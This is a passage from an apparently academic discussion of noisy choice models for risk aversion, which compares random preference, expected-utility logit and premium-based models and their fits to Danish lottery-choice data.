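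Keffert and Schweizer's own version of the conflict arises at finite risk aversion and does not depend on the value ½. Suppose a model gives Y a higher chance of being chosen over X whenever the premium for Y over X is larger. This premium is 0.077 cents at γ = 6 and 0.059 cents at γ = 7, so the agent with γ = 7 must choose Y less often, and the model is not monotone on this pair. The same happens on every single-crossing pair whose premium falls over some range of γ. Therefore, if a model is monotone on all single-crossing pairs, its choice probabilities cannot follow the strength of preference, at least as measured by the premium. Keffert and Schweizer conclude that requiring monotonicity on all these pairs amounts to requiring an ordinal model.

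Both versions depend on the utility family. The limiting argument needs a family in which risk aversion grows until only the worst payoff counts, and in some of the families that Sung and Wincelberg recommend, it never gets that high. An example is the equicautious family u(x) = log(m + x), with m no lower than zero. When an even chance of $4 or $10 is compared with a spread that replaces the $10 by equal chances of $8 and $12, the utility gap in favour of the original lottery rises from 0.0025 at m = 10 to 0.0102 at m = 0, so the preference is still strict at the family's highest level of risk aversion. Logit on expected utility is then both monotone and continuous on this pair.

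### Whether indifference means one half

The main argument for one half is symmetry. If the agent sees no difference in value between two lotteries, the agent's preferences cannot favour either. The value also follows from the definition of weak utility, because two equally good lotteries must each be chosen with probability at least one half. Keffert and Schweizer use the same convention in their estimates, counting half a choice for each lottery when a participant reports being indifferent.

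The conflict remains as long as all indifferent agents choose Y with the same probability c, whatever c is. They need not toss a fair coin, and may instead break ties by taking the option on the left or the one whose payoffs are easier to read. In Keffert and Schweizer's pair, the agent at γ = 4.91 is also indifferent, so a monotone and continuous P starts at c there, never falls, and converges to c as γ grows. It must therefore equal c at every γ above 4.91, although all these agents strictly prefer Y.

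Repeated choices offer little direct evidence on c. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries five times each, and let them avoid choosing at a small expected cost. About a quarter of the participants made all 75 decisions in line with a fixed ranking of the lotteries that allowed ties, and about a fifth made them all in line with expected utility. Roughly half of these consistent people revealed at least one tie between different lotteries. Genuine indifference therefore seems common enough to matter, but five presentations of each menu are too few to show much about how people choose when they are indifferent. Someone who tosses a fair coin between two lotteries will split five choices three to two about 63 per cent of the time, and someone who chooses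 one of them with probability 0.7 will do so 44 per cent of the time.

Ties are also hard to recognise. Dohmen and Gerasimou recall that Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that if every inconsistent choice is read as indifference, indifference will probably turn up everywhere. In a noisy model, someone who slightly prefers one lottery switches almost as often as someone who is indifferent.

A different objection is that Keffert and Schweizer chose the wrong limiting agent. When γ or α is very large, an agent's ranking of two lotteries depends on the lowest payoff whose probability differs between them, and the agent prefers the lottery that makes this payoff less likely. In the pair above, both lotteries pay $4 with probability 1/3, so the ranking depends on the $9 payoff, which only X can give. One could define the limiting agent as someone who always ranks lotteries this way. That agent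 strictly prefers Y, so a random preference model in which the probability of choosing Y approaches one has the correct limit.

But this alternative agent's ranking is also discontinuous. If the $4 in X rises by any amount, however small, while the $4 in Y stays the same, the lowest payoff whose probability differs becomes $4. Only Y can give that payoff, so the agent switches to X. By contrast, the agent who looks only at the worst payoff now values X more than Y by exactly the amount added. Redefining the limiting agent therefore removes the discontinuity in risk aversion but creates one in the payoffs.

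### A jump when the worst payoff changes

Keffert and Schweizer use a change of this kind to show how discontinuity at infinity affects choice probabilities. In their example, every agent with γ above 1.20 prefers Y. Adding a cent to the worst payoff of the riskier lottery limits that preference to agents with γ between 1.22 and 10.16.

The following pair of lotteries behaves in nearly the same way. X pays 4 + e, 6 or 14 dollars with equal chances, and Y pays $4 with probability 1/3 or $9 with probability 2/3. When e = 0, CRRA agents switch from X to Y at γ = 1.20 as γ rises, and never switch back. When e is one cent, they switch to Y at 1.22 and back to X at 10.2, because beyond that point the extra cent in the worst case outweighs X's less favourable upside. The upper switching point is 14.9 when e is a tenth of a cent and 19.9 when e is a hundredth of a cent. It rises by about five with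 each tenfold cut in e, so it goes to infinity slowly as e goes to zero.

The next example is an agent with γ = 15. The random preference model in the table has logistic shocks with a precision of 2.5, about what Keffert and Schweizer estimate from the Danish data. The certainty-equivalent logit has a precision of 10 per dollar.

| e | Upper switching point | Chance of Y, random preference | Chance of Y, logit on certainty equivalents |
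|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | almost exactly 100% | 50.3% |
| 0.01 cents | 19.9 | 99.9995% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 cents | 14.9 | 47% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 cents | 13.5 | 2% | 49.7% |
| 1 cent | 10.2 | 0.0006% | 47.6% |

One cent moves the random preference agent from almost certainly choosing Y to almost certainly choosing X. If the model included a 5 per cent tremble, the probability of choosing Y would fall from 95 to 5 per cent. In the certainty-equivalent model, the cent changes the probability by less than three percentage points.

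Part of this contrast comes from the chosen precision. With a precision of 1,000 per dollar, the certainty-equivalent agent would notice differences of a tenth of a cent, and the chance of Y would drop from 74 per cent to almost nothing. The models differ in how their sensitivity changes with risk aversion. At a fixed precision, the effect of a cent in the certainty-equivalent model levels off as γ grows. In the random preference model, the change in e that reverses the choice keeps shrinking, from around a tenth of a cent at γ = 15 to around a hundredth of a cent at γ = 20.

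At any given γ, however, the random preference model has no jump. Write γ_L(e) and γ_U(e) for the lower and upper switching points, and Ψ for the distribution function of the shock. The agent chooses Y when the drawn parameter lies between the two points, so

P(Y) = Ψ(γ_U(e) − γ) − Ψ(γ_L(e) − γ).

Both switching points and the probability change continuously with e. As e falls to zero, γ_U(e) goes to infinity, the first term goes to one, and P(Y) approaches 1 − Ψ(1.20 − γ), its value at e = 0. Ma's characterisation of random expected utility implies continuity more generally, for well-behaved distributions over smooth utility functions on a bounded range of payoffs.

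The discontinuity appears only when γ also goes to infinity, because the order of the two limits then matters. If e goes to zero first and γ then goes to infinity, the chance of Y tends to one. If γ goes to infinity while e stays positive, both terms in the formula vanish and the chance of Y tends to zero, however small e is. In the certainty-equivalent model, the chance of Y for a very large γ is close to 1/(1 + exp(λe)). This tends to one half as e goes to zero, and taking the limits in the other order also gives one half.

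Both the tremble model and a random preference model with continuous shocks break continuity at infinite risk aversion, but the tremble model also breaks it at ordinary indifference points. An agent with γ = 15 who trembles 10 per cent of the time chooses Y in 90 per cent of trials when e is below about 0.097 cents and in 10 per cent when e is above it. The same jump occurs at e = 0 when γ passes 1.20.

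### How far the objection reaches

An ordinal modeller can reasonably reply that the underlying preference really does switch at every finite level of risk aversion. An agent with γ = 15 needs only about a tenth of a cent more in the worst case to prefer X, so a whole cent is more than enough. An expected-utility maximiser with no noise would also switch, and more abruptly. On this view, the random preference model correctly reflects what the utility function implies, and if the switch seems absurd, the problem is expected utility with extreme parameters.

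No one is infinitely risk averse, either. The agent with γ = 15 values a 50-50 chance of $4 or a larger prize at no more than about $4.20, even if the larger prize is a million dollars. Since the smallest coin is a cent, an experimenter who pays in cash could make only agents with γ above 10.2 switch back to X in this pair. A defect that appears only at such values would matter very little to an applied economist.

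The cardinal modeller answers that the limit only exaggerates something that happens at lower values. The next table keeps e at zero and uses the same two models.

| γ | Premium for Y over X | Chance of Y, random preference | Chance of Y, logit on certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 cents | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 21 cents | 98.9% | 93% |
| 6 | 8 cents | 99.9994% | 71% |
| 10 | 1 cent | almost exactly 100% | 53% |
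| 15 | 0.1 cents | almost exactly 100% | 50.3% |

At γ = 2 the models agree. Between γ = 3 and γ = 6, the premium falls by more than half, while in the random preference model the chance of choosing X drops from about one in 90 to about one in 160,000. An agent with γ = 6 is cautious enough to accept $4.59 in place of an even chance of $4 or $10, but is still far from the limiting agent. It seems unlikely that such a person would make an eight-cent mistake only once in 160,000 choices. A tremble would set a minimum error rate, but that minimum would not depend on how much the mistake cost.

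The certainty-equivalent model also has an awkward implication, since the agent with γ = 6 chooses the riskier lottery four times as often as the agent with γ = 3. An analyst who saw only this pair would mistake the more cautious agent for the less cautious one. Keffert and Schweizer's advice to avoid such pairs works when the analyst designs the experiment, but someone who studies insurance contracts or other field choices cannot choose the pairs.

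Whether a small premium should lead to errors depends on the source of the noise. If people choose inconsistently because they are unsure how much risk they want to bear, a small premium should not cause errors, because at γ = 6 nearly every preference the agent might draw favours Y. If they know what they want but misjudge what each lottery is worth to them, errors should become common as the premium approaches zero. Keffert and Schweizer expect both kinds of mistake to occur in different situations and doubt that any one model will consistently outperform the others.

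## A weaker monotonicity requirement and a model built on premia

Keffert and Schweizer still test cardinal models for monotonicity, but on fewer pairs of lotteries. In their view, a more risk-averse agent should choose the safer lottery more often only where the preference for it grows with risk aversion, as measured by the compensating premium. They then build a cardinal model that always passes this test.

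### Premium-ordered pairs

A pair of lotteries is premium-ordered if π_θ(X, Y), the premium in favour of the safer lottery Y, never falls as θ rises. A model meets the weaker standard if it is monotone on all such pairs. A premium that never falls can change sign only once, from negative to positive, so every premium-ordered pair is single-crossing. Random preference models are monotone on all single-crossing pairs and therefore meet the weaker standard too.

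Single-crossing gives another way to state the definition. For any m ≥ 0, the premium is at least m exactly when the agent likes Y at least as much as X + m, the lottery X with m added to every payoff. The premium therefore never falls if and only if the pair stays single-crossing after one adds any fixed amount to every payoff of either lottery.

The earlier choice between X ($4, $9 or $12) and Y ($4 or $10) fails this requirement under CRRA. If every payoff of X rises by 0.05 cents, the agent with γ = 5 prefers X, the agent with γ = 6 prefers Y, and the agent with γ = 10 prefers X again.

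A still weaker standard requires monotonicity only when one option is a sure amount. Blavatskyy proved that expected utility with added noise fails even this test, but the test has no implications for choices between two risky lotteries, which many experiments use. Passing these tests also doesn't show that a model is good, since, as Keffert and Schweizer point out, an agent who ignores the lotteries and picks at random passes them all.

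### Designs that qualify

Most pairs that experimenters use are premium-ordered. The simplest case is a choice between a lottery X and a sure amount y. If the agent prefers y, the premium π is the amount that must be added to X to make its certainty equivalent equal to y. By Pratt's theorem, a more risk-averse agent has a lower certainty equivalent for X + π and so requires a larger π. If the agent prefers X, the premium is y minus the certainty equivalent of X, and this difference also rises with risk aversion.

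Holt and Laury's price lists use pairs of two-payoff lotteries with the same probabilities. X pays a with probability p and b otherwise, while Y pays c with probability p and d otherwise, where a < b, c < d, and the payoffs of X are further apart than those of Y. Keffert and Schweizer prove that such pairs are premium-ordered under CRRA and CARA by differentiating the equation that defines the premium. A shorter argument works for any utility functions that are ordered in Pratt's sense.

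Take an agent with utility u who prefers Y, and add the premium π to X so that the agent becomes indifferent. Neither lottery can now dominate the other. Since X still has the wider spread of payoffs, this means that

a + π < c < d < b + π.

At indifference, the advantage of Y in the bad case exactly offsets its disadvantage in the good case:

p[u(c) − u(a + π)] = (1 − p)[u(b + π) − u(d)].

A more risk-averse agent has the utility function f(u), where f is increasing and concave. Because f is steeper at low values than at high ones, it gives relatively more weight to the utility difference on the left, which lies between lower payoffs. The more risk-averse agent therefore prefers Y to X + π, and needs more than π added to X to be indifferent. If the first agent prefers X, the same argument with money added to Y shows that the more risk-averse agent needs a smaller addition to Y. In both cases,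 the premium in favour of Y rises.

A pair also qualifies if X is Y plus an independent risk S, provided that absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth. This condition holds for CARA and for CRRA with γ of zero or more. Someone who already holds Y values a sure change of s at v(s) = E[u(Y + s)]. Romer and colleagues showed that, under this condition, making u more risk averse also makes v more risk averse. Under v, the choice between X and Y is a choice between the risk S and a sure change of zero, so the result for sure amounts applies.

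The main losses are mean-preserving spreads that put most of the extra risk on the best payoffs. For a small added risk with mean zero and variance V(y) when Y pays y,

π ≈ ½ × the average of A(y)V(y),

where A(y) is absolute risk aversion and the weight on each payoff is proportional to its probability times u′(y). More risk aversion raises A(y), which increases the premium, but it also moves weight towards the worst payoffs. If the worst payoffs carry no extra risk, the second effect eventually wins. Keffert and Schweizer cite a 2024 result by Balter and colleagues that the premium rises if A(y)V(y) decreases with y. Under CARA, the added variance must then be no larger at good payoffs than at bad ones. Under CRRA it can grow in proportion to the payoff, but no faster.

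No general rule covers lotteries with three or more payoffs, but an analyst can compute the premium for a range of parameter values and check whether it ever falls.

### The premium-based model

The model scores each lottery in a menu by the premium it would need to match the lottery with the highest expected utility at the agent's θ. The score is minus this premium, so the best lottery scores zero. The agent adds an independent error to each score and picks the lottery with the highest total. One can read the model as describing an agent who compares lotteries in dollars and sometimes misjudges how far one falls short of the best.

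Suppose the menu contains X ($1 or $60), W ($4 with probability 0.9 or $20 with probability 0.1) and a sure $5. An agent with γ = 0.5 slightly prefers W to the other two.

| Option | Premium needed to match W | Chance, premium-based logit (λ = 1) | Chance, random preference (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 47% | 37% |
| Sure $5 | $0.05 | 44% | 44% |
| X | $1.64 | 9% | 19% |

In the premium-based model, the agent is always most likely to choose the best lottery. The random preference model lacks this property. Here the agent is most likely to choose the sure $5, because the agent is more likely to draw a γ at which the $5 is best than one at which W is best.

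With two lotteries, monotonicity follows almost at once. If Y is better, it scores zero and X scores −π_θ(X, Y). If X is better, it scores zero and Y scores −π_θ(Y, X), which equals π_θ(X, Y). In both cases, the score of Y minus the score of X is π_θ(X, Y), so

P(Y) = F(λπ_θ(X, Y)).

On a premium-ordered pair, the premium never falls as γ rises, and since F is increasing, the chance of choosing Y never falls either. In the choice between X and the sure $5, under a logit version with λ = 1, the chance of choosing X is 87 per cent at γ = 0, 17 per cent at γ = 0.5, 6 per cent at γ = 1 and 2 per cent at γ = 5. Under logit on expected utility, that chance later rises again.

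The choice probabilities are also continuous in θ. When Y is better, the premium solves

E[u_θ(X + π)] − E[u_θ(Y)] = 0.

The left side changes continuously with θ and rises strictly with π, so a small change in θ moves the solution only slightly. In larger menus, there is also no jump where the best lottery changes, because the old and new best lotteries are equally good at that point and every other lottery needs the same premium to match either.

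For a pair of lotteries with the same worst payoff, the probability of choosing Y returns to one half as the premium shrinks toward zero. The model is therefore continuous at infinity but not monotone on every single-crossing pair.

Measuring noise in dollars also removes the problematic effect of stakes in CRRA models with noise on expected utility. Tripling every payoff triples every CRRA agent's premium, so larger stakes cannot change whether Anne or Bob from the earlier example makes the safer choice more often.

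### Certainty equivalents and CARA

Under CARA, the premium is the gap between the certainty equivalents, so a model with noise on certainty equivalents is the same as the premium-based model and passes the test. Keffert and Schweizer prove that the model with noise on certainty equivalents passes for no other utility functions.

Their proof compares a lottery with a better copy of itself. Let X be an even chance of $8 or $10, and let Y be X + 2, an even chance of $10 or $12. The premium is exactly $2 for every agent, so the pair is premium-ordered. The gap between the certainty equivalents is $2 for a risk-neutral agent (11 − 9) and again $2 for an infinitely risk-averse one (10 − 8). If the gap never falls in between, it must equal $2 throughout. Repeating the argument for every lottery and every added amount c gives

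CE_θ(X + c) = CE_θ(X) + c

for every positive θ, and only CARA utility has this property. Under CRRA, the gap rises to about $2.07 near γ = 13 and then falls back.

No experimenter would use the pair that produced the seven-cent violation, but Keffert and Schweizer also found violations in the Danish data. All 40 pairs there are premium-ordered under CRRA, yet the certainty-equivalent model is non-monotone on 36 of them. The other four are choices between two sure amounts.

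In one of the 36 pairs, X gives even chances of 4,500 or 50 kroner and Y gives even chances of 2,500 or 1,000. The table uses a logit model with λ = 0.002 per krone for both measures.

| γ | Gap in certainty equivalents | Premium for Y | Chance of Y, certainty equivalents | Chance of Y, premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −525 | −525 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 291 | 134 | 64% | 57% |
| 1 | 1,107 | 455 | 90% | 71% |
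| 1.67 | 1,344 | 702 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 1,242 | 893 | 92% | 86% |
| 5 | 1,122 | 944 | 90% | 87% |
| Limit | 950 | 950 | 87% | 87% |

The certainty-equivalent gap peaks at γ = 1.67 because the certainty equivalent of X approaches its worst payoff sooner than that of Y does. At that point, the agent values X at 131 kroner, not far above its worst payoff of 50, and Y at 1,475 kroner, which can still fall to 1,000. Further increases in γ therefore lower the value of Y more than that of X. Values of γ around 2 are plausible for real people, so an analyst who fits this model to choices from one such pair could find two values of γ that fit equally well.

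Wilcox's contextual utility also fails the weaker requirement. Keffert and Schweizer compare a lottery that pays $2, $3, $8 or $10 with equal chances to one that pays $4 or $7 with equal chances. The pair is premium-ordered under CRRA, but the utility gap divided by the utility range rises to about 0.27 near γ = 5.5 and then falls towards 0.25.

A model that fails the monotonicity requirement can still be the right one to use. Keffert and Schweizer imagine a world in which everyone has CRRA preferences and compares certainty equivalents with small additive errors. Econometricians there would be wrong to switch to the premium-based model just because it is monotone on more pairs. They should keep the correct model and change the experiment to offer choices between a lottery and a sure amount.

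### Menus of three or more lotteries

The monotonicity proof covers only pairs, and in larger menus the premium-based model can give a worse lottery a higher chance than a better one. Keffert and Schweizer illustrate this with a sure $4, an even chance of $1 or $10, and an even chance of $2 or $3. They state that γ = 4, but their certainty equivalents belong to γ = 2, and one of the premia should be $1.56 instead of the printed $2.56. The example works with γ = 2 and the corrected premium, but not with γ = 4.

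| Option | Certainty equivalent at γ = 2 | Premium needed to match $4 | Chance, premium-based logit (λ = 1) | Chance, cumulative version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $4 | $4.00 | 0 | 69% | 74% |
| $2 or $3 | $2.40 | $1.56 | 14% | 15% |
| $1 or $10 | $1.82 | $1.42 | 17% | 11% |

The agent prefers "$2 or $3" to "$1 or $10" but chooses it less often. The low value of "$1 or $10" comes almost entirely from the $1 payoff, where extra money raises utility most, so a modest addition makes the lottery as good as the sure $4. The ranking of the two probabilities reverses if the menu does not include the sure $4, in which case the agent chooses "$2 or $3" 59 per cent of the time.

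The cumulative version of the model restores the order by adding up premia one rank at a time. At γ = 2, it takes $0.36 to make "$1 or $10" as good as "$2 or $3", and $1.56 to make "$2 or $3" as good as the sure $4, so the score of "$1 or $10" is −1.92. Scores can now only fall from one rank to the next, so a worse lottery is never more likely to be chosen than a better one.

The drawback is that the choice probabilities jump when two lotteries below the top swap ranks. In this menu, the swap happens near γ = 1.41. Just below that value, "$1 or $10" ranks second and needs an extra $0.97 to match the sure $4. Just above it, "$2 or $3" ranks second and needs an extra $1.54. The two lotteries are equally good at the swap, so the step between their scores is zero, and both scores drop from −0.97 to −1.54 as γ rises past it. With λ = 1, the chance of choosing the sure $4 jumps from 57 to 70 per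 cent, although the agent's preferences have hardly changed.

The choice probabilities in the basic version do not jump, but they differ between the two lotteries even when the lotteries are equally good. At γ = 1.41, the agent chooses "$1 or $10" 24 per cent of the time and "$2 or $3" 13 per cent of the time. Keffert and Schweizer mostly prefer the basic version, but add that the choice between versions should depend on which is closer to how people decide. The versions coincide when there are only two lotteries, so data on pairs cannot show which is closer.

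### Which pairs should count

Under CARA, Keffert and Schweizer prove that noise on certainty equivalents is monotone, while Sung and Wincelberg prove that it produces reversals. The two results are consistent because they concern different pairs of lotteries. Sung and Wincelberg consider every lottery and its mean-preserving spreads, including pairs that are not premium-ordered.

With equal noise under CARA, a more risk-averse agent chooses the safer lottery less often exactly when that agent's premium is smaller. By definition, a pair where this happens is not premium-ordered. One example, from Apesteguia and Ballester, is an even chance of $1 or $5 against a lottery with the same mean that pays $1 or $21. In a logit model with λ = 1, raising α from 0.24 to 1 shrinks the premium and lowers the probability of the safer choice from 75 to 64 per cent. A sure $10 and an even chance of $4 or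 $16 are premium-ordered, so a more risk-averse agent never chooses the sure $10 less often.

Sung and Wincelberg's theorem also applies to the premium-based model. When Y is better, the utility gap between the lotteries is the premium π multiplied by the average marginal utility between X and X + π. The premium is therefore the gap divided by this average, which is a continuous noise scale of the kind the theorem allows. So under CRRA or CARA, the premium-based model must have reversals on some spreads.

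One of them is the earlier pair in which both lotteries have a 90 per cent chance of paying $1. The premium for the safer lottery is about 5 cents for Anne and 17 cents for Bob. Given their noise levels in dollars, Anne chooses the safer lottery 53 per cent of the time and Bob 57 per cent.

The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about what to give up. Keffert and Schweizer stop using such pairs as tests, while Sung and Wincelberg give up CRRA and CARA utility.

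Restricting the pairs works well for measuring risk aversion in an experiment, since the standard designs satisfy the restriction. It is less useful for prediction, because an analyst might estimate γ from premium-ordered pairs and then use the model to forecast choices between other lotteries, where the reversals remain.

Whether a pair qualifies also depends on the assumed utility family. Consider an even chance of $4 or $10 and a spread that replaces the $10 with equal chances of $8 or $12. Under CRRA, the premium for the original lottery over the spread rises from zero at γ = 0, then falls back toward zero as γ grows. Under log(m + x), one of the families that Sung and Wincelberg recommend, the premium rises from 4 cents at m = 10 to 6 cents at m = 0, the most risk-averse member of the family. Changing the family in this way makes the preference grow stronger with risk aversion, which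 should satisfy both sides.

The other recommended families do not always have this effect. Suppose everyone's utility is a mixture of the CRRA functions with γ = 2 and γ = 4. The first agent puts no weight on the more risk-averse function, and the second puts a weight of 0.99 on it. With the scaling that prevents reversals, the utility gap between the same two lotteries is 0.0021 for the first agent and 0.0065 for the second, so the second chooses the safer lottery more often. But the premium is 5.7 cents for the first agent and 2.8 cents for the second. The more risk-averse agent makes fewer mistakes even though each mistake costs less money. Keffert and Schweizer made this objection to ordinal models, but it also applies to this cardinal model.

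A third view is that the noise causes the problem. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, use simulated lottery tasks to argue that estimates can be distorted when the analyst imposes one error scale on tasks with different utility scales, and that allowing a few error scales makes estimation stable again. This may be enough to recover γ from a given set of tasks, but it does not remove the reversals that Sung and Wincelberg derive for other lotteries, because their theorem already allows the noise to vary continuously across pairs of lotteries.

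## What fits to existing choice data show

The proofs imply that equal noise on expected utility will lower the estimated γ of very risk-averse people. Apesteguia and Ballester tested this on choices from a 2008 field experiment by Andersen and colleagues with a representative sample of 253 Danish adults. Keffert and Schweizer later fitted five models to the same data, estimating γ separately for each person. They fitted each model once with the same noise for everyone and once with individual noise. Of the ten versions, only the expected-utility model with the same noise for everyone badly distorted the estimates.

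### The Danish price lists

Participants answered four blocks of questions in the style of Holt and Laury. Within a block, the payoffs stayed the same and the chance of the higher payoff in each lottery rose from 0.1 in question 1 to 1 in question 10.

| Block | X, the riskier lottery (kroner) | Y, the safer lottery (kroner) | Switching point, question 1 | Switching point, question 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
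| 1 | 3,850 or 100 | 2,000 or 1,600 | −1.71 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 4,000 or 500 | 2,250 or 1,500 | −1.45 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 4,000 or 150 | 2,000 or 1,750 | −1.84 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 4,500 or 50 | 2,500 or 1,000 | −0.75 | 1.20 |

Keffert and Schweizer print the safer payoffs of block 3 as 2,250 and 1,500, the same as in block 2, but those payoffs would not produce the lowest switching point they report, −1.84.

116 people answered all 40 questions. Another 67 answered only questions 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 in each block, and the remaining 70 answered only questions 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 in each block, for a total of 7,928 choices. Participants could also say they were indifferent, and did so 5 per cent of the time.

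Question 10 offers two sure amounts, so it can reveal mistakes but not risk aversion. The other 36 questions place γ within an interval. Someone with γ = 0.75 who makes no mistakes picks Y in the first seven questions of block 1 and X from question 8 on. These choices put γ between 0.68 and 0.97, and the other blocks narrow the interval.

The brackets end at −1.84 and 2.21. People who make no mistakes choose Y in all 36 questions if their γ is above 2.21, whether it is 3 or 30, and X in all 36 if it is below −1.84. Any estimate outside this range therefore depends on the assumed shape of the noise. The range is narrower for people who answered only 24 questions. Its upper end is 1.16 for those who did not see questions 8 and 9, and its lower end is −0.52 for those who did not see questions 1 and 2.

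### One γ for the whole sample

Apesteguia and Ballester first estimated a single γ, λ and tremble rate for everyone. Logit on expected utility gave γ = 0.66, and the random preference model gave 0.75. They then resampled the people in the data 10,000 times and refitted both models to each resample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two estimates of γ ran from 0.065 to 0.134.

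A pooled fit counts differences between people as noise. This noise is easy to interpret in the random preference model, where the estimated λ of 2.5 can describe a population whose γ has a standard deviation of 0.73. The expected-utility model instead represents people with different tastes as one person who repeatedly misjudges lotteries.

Keffert and Schweizer reproduced both estimates and added three more models.

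| Model | γ (standard error) | λ | Tremble rate | Monotone on the Danish pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit on expected utility | 0.661 (0.031) | 0.275 | 3.4% | No |
| Contextual utility | 0.676 (0.033) | 8.598 | 2.7% | Yes |
| Logit on certainty equivalents | 0.738 (0.034) | 0.002 per krone | 2.6% | No |
| Random preference | 0.752 (0.042) | 2.495 | 5.1% | Yes |
| Premium-based logit | 0.872 (0.049) | 0.003 per krone | 4.8% | Yes |

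Apesteguia and Ballester interpret the gap between 0.66 and 0.75 as a bias in the expected-utility model. The larger table makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to non-monotonicity. Contextual utility is monotone on every Danish pair, yet it gives almost the same estimate as the expected-utility model. Logit on certainty equivalents is non-monotone on 36 of the pairs, but its estimate is close to that of the random preference model. The estimates from the three monotone models differ by up to 0.20, about twice the gap between 0.66 and 0.75.

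Models with similar estimates of γ can predict different choices. In question 5 of block 2, the fitted expected-utility model gives Y a probability of 57 per cent, and the random preference model gives it 65 per cent. In question 5 of block 4, the figures are 78 and 71 per cent. All 253 people answered these questions, so the sampling error in the observed shares is only about three percentage points. The pooled data could help to distinguish the two models, but a poor fit might also come from the assumption that everyone shares one γ.

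### The most risk-averse participants

Apesteguia and Ballester ranked participants by how often they chose the riskier lottery, then refitted both models to the more risk-averse part of the sample to see whether the gap widened.

| Sample | γ, logit on expected utility | λ | γ, random preference | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.275 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 4.6 | 1.23 | 2.8 |
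| Most risk-averse quarter | 1.37 | 62 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.46 | 129 | 1.87 | 2.7 |

The gap grows from 14 per cent in the full sample to 28 per cent in the most risk-averse fifth. The λ of the expected-utility model also rises more than 400-fold, while the λ of the random preference model hardly changes.

The rise in λ follows from the scale of CRRA utility. In question 5 of block 1, the utility gap in favour of Y is 12.7 at γ = 0.5, 1.06 at γ = 1 and 0.0046 at γ = 2. For an agent to choose Y in 95 per cent of trials, λ must be 0.23 at γ = 0.5, 2.8 at γ = 1 and about 645 at γ = 2. If λ stays at the pooled value of 0.275, an agent with γ = 2 chooses Y in only about half of trials.

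Apesteguia and Ballester also refitted the models with λ held at its full-sample value. For the most risk-averse half, the expected-utility estimate falls to 0.69, compared with 1.27 in the random preference model. For the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates are 0.71 and 1.92. Most of the potential distortion therefore comes from using the same λ for people with different γ, though a smaller gap remains when λ can adjust to the group.

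One weakness of the ranking is that participants did not all answer the same questions. In block 1, three people who all have γ = 0.75 and make no mistakes can pick X at different rates. The one who sees every question picks it in two of the nine risky pairs, the one who sees questions 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 picks it in two of five, and the one who sees questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 never picks it. The "most risk-averse" groups therefore probably contain too many of the 70 people who did not see questions 8 and 9. Apesteguia and Ballester report similar results with a second ranking method, and the comparison between the models still holds because they fit both to the same people. However, the estimates are less reliable as measures of how risk averse the top fifth is.

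Apesteguia and Ballester also compared the models in a setting where their theory predicts almost no difference. The same Danes made 15,180 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Additive noise can distort estimates of impatience too, but with these payments it does so only at discount rates above 425 per cent a year. The estimated rates were 27.4 per cent with additive noise and 26.5 per cent with random preferences, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. This supports their account of when additive noise distorts estimates.

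### A separate γ for each person

Keffert and Schweizer fit each model in a shared-noise version, where everyone has the same λ and tremble rate, and an individual-noise version, where each person has their own. If a model measures γ well, the two versions should give roughly the same estimate of γ for the same person.

For four of the five models, at least 199 of the 253 estimates change by less than 0.2, and at least 165 by less than 0.1. Many of the larger changes are for people whose estimates lie outside the range that the questions can identify, or whose choices are so erratic that CRRA describes them poorly.

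The expected-utility model is the exception. With shared noise, its estimates all lie between −1 and 1, so everyone whose γ is above 1 gets an estimate that is too low. Only 89 people have a shared-noise estimate within 0.2 of their individual-noise estimate. With individual noise, its estimates largely agree with those of the other four models.

Barseghyan and colleagues had argued that the problem would be worst when people share one noise level, and these results support that argument. They also lend some support to *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model* (Conte and Hey, 2018), a reply to Apesteguia and Ballester. According to Keffert and Schweizer, the reply deals mostly with the expected-utility model. On the Danish lotteries, an analyst who estimates each person's noise can still add it to expected utility and get much the same γ as with random preferences. The result may not hold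 at other stakes, where Sung and Wincelberg's theorem still implies reversals.

The certainty-equivalent model is also non-monotone on the Danish pairs, but its shared-noise estimates are not squeezed together. Keffert and Schweizer attribute this to certainty equivalents staying on the same monetary scale for everyone.

Keffert and Schweizer also counted which model fits each person best, meaning that it gives that person's actual choices the highest probability.

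| Model | Best fit, individual noise | Best fit, shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Premium-based logit | 104 | 47 |
| Random preference | 102 | 51 |
| Logit on expected utility | 99 | 32 |
| Contextual utility | 68 | 60 |
| Logit on certainty equivalents | 60 | 63 |

The first column adds up to more than 253 because of ties. For example, 38 people made choices that fit some value of γ without any mistake, and all five models can match them perfectly. Without these 38, the premium-based model fits 66 people best, the random preference model 64 and the expected-utility model 61. The order changes with shared noise. Keffert and Schweizer write that contextual utility then comes first, but in their table certainty equivalents lead by three people. The counts also don't measure how much better the winning model fits. They give no reason to prefer either ordinal or cardinal models.

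A model can also fit a participant's choices perfectly while giving an absurd description of their preferences. Three participants chose Y every time, even when it was the smaller of two sure amounts, which no expected-utility agent who likes money would do. The fitted models can match these choices exactly by describing an extreme risk lover who always picks the option they like less. Anyone who looked only at the estimate of γ would conclude that these three people love risk, even though they never chose the riskier lottery.

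### How little separates the classes on these pairs

In all 36 risky pairs, each lottery has two payoffs. Both the random preference model and the premium-based model predict more safe choices as γ rises, and the models differ mainly in how close the probability of a safe choice gets to one.

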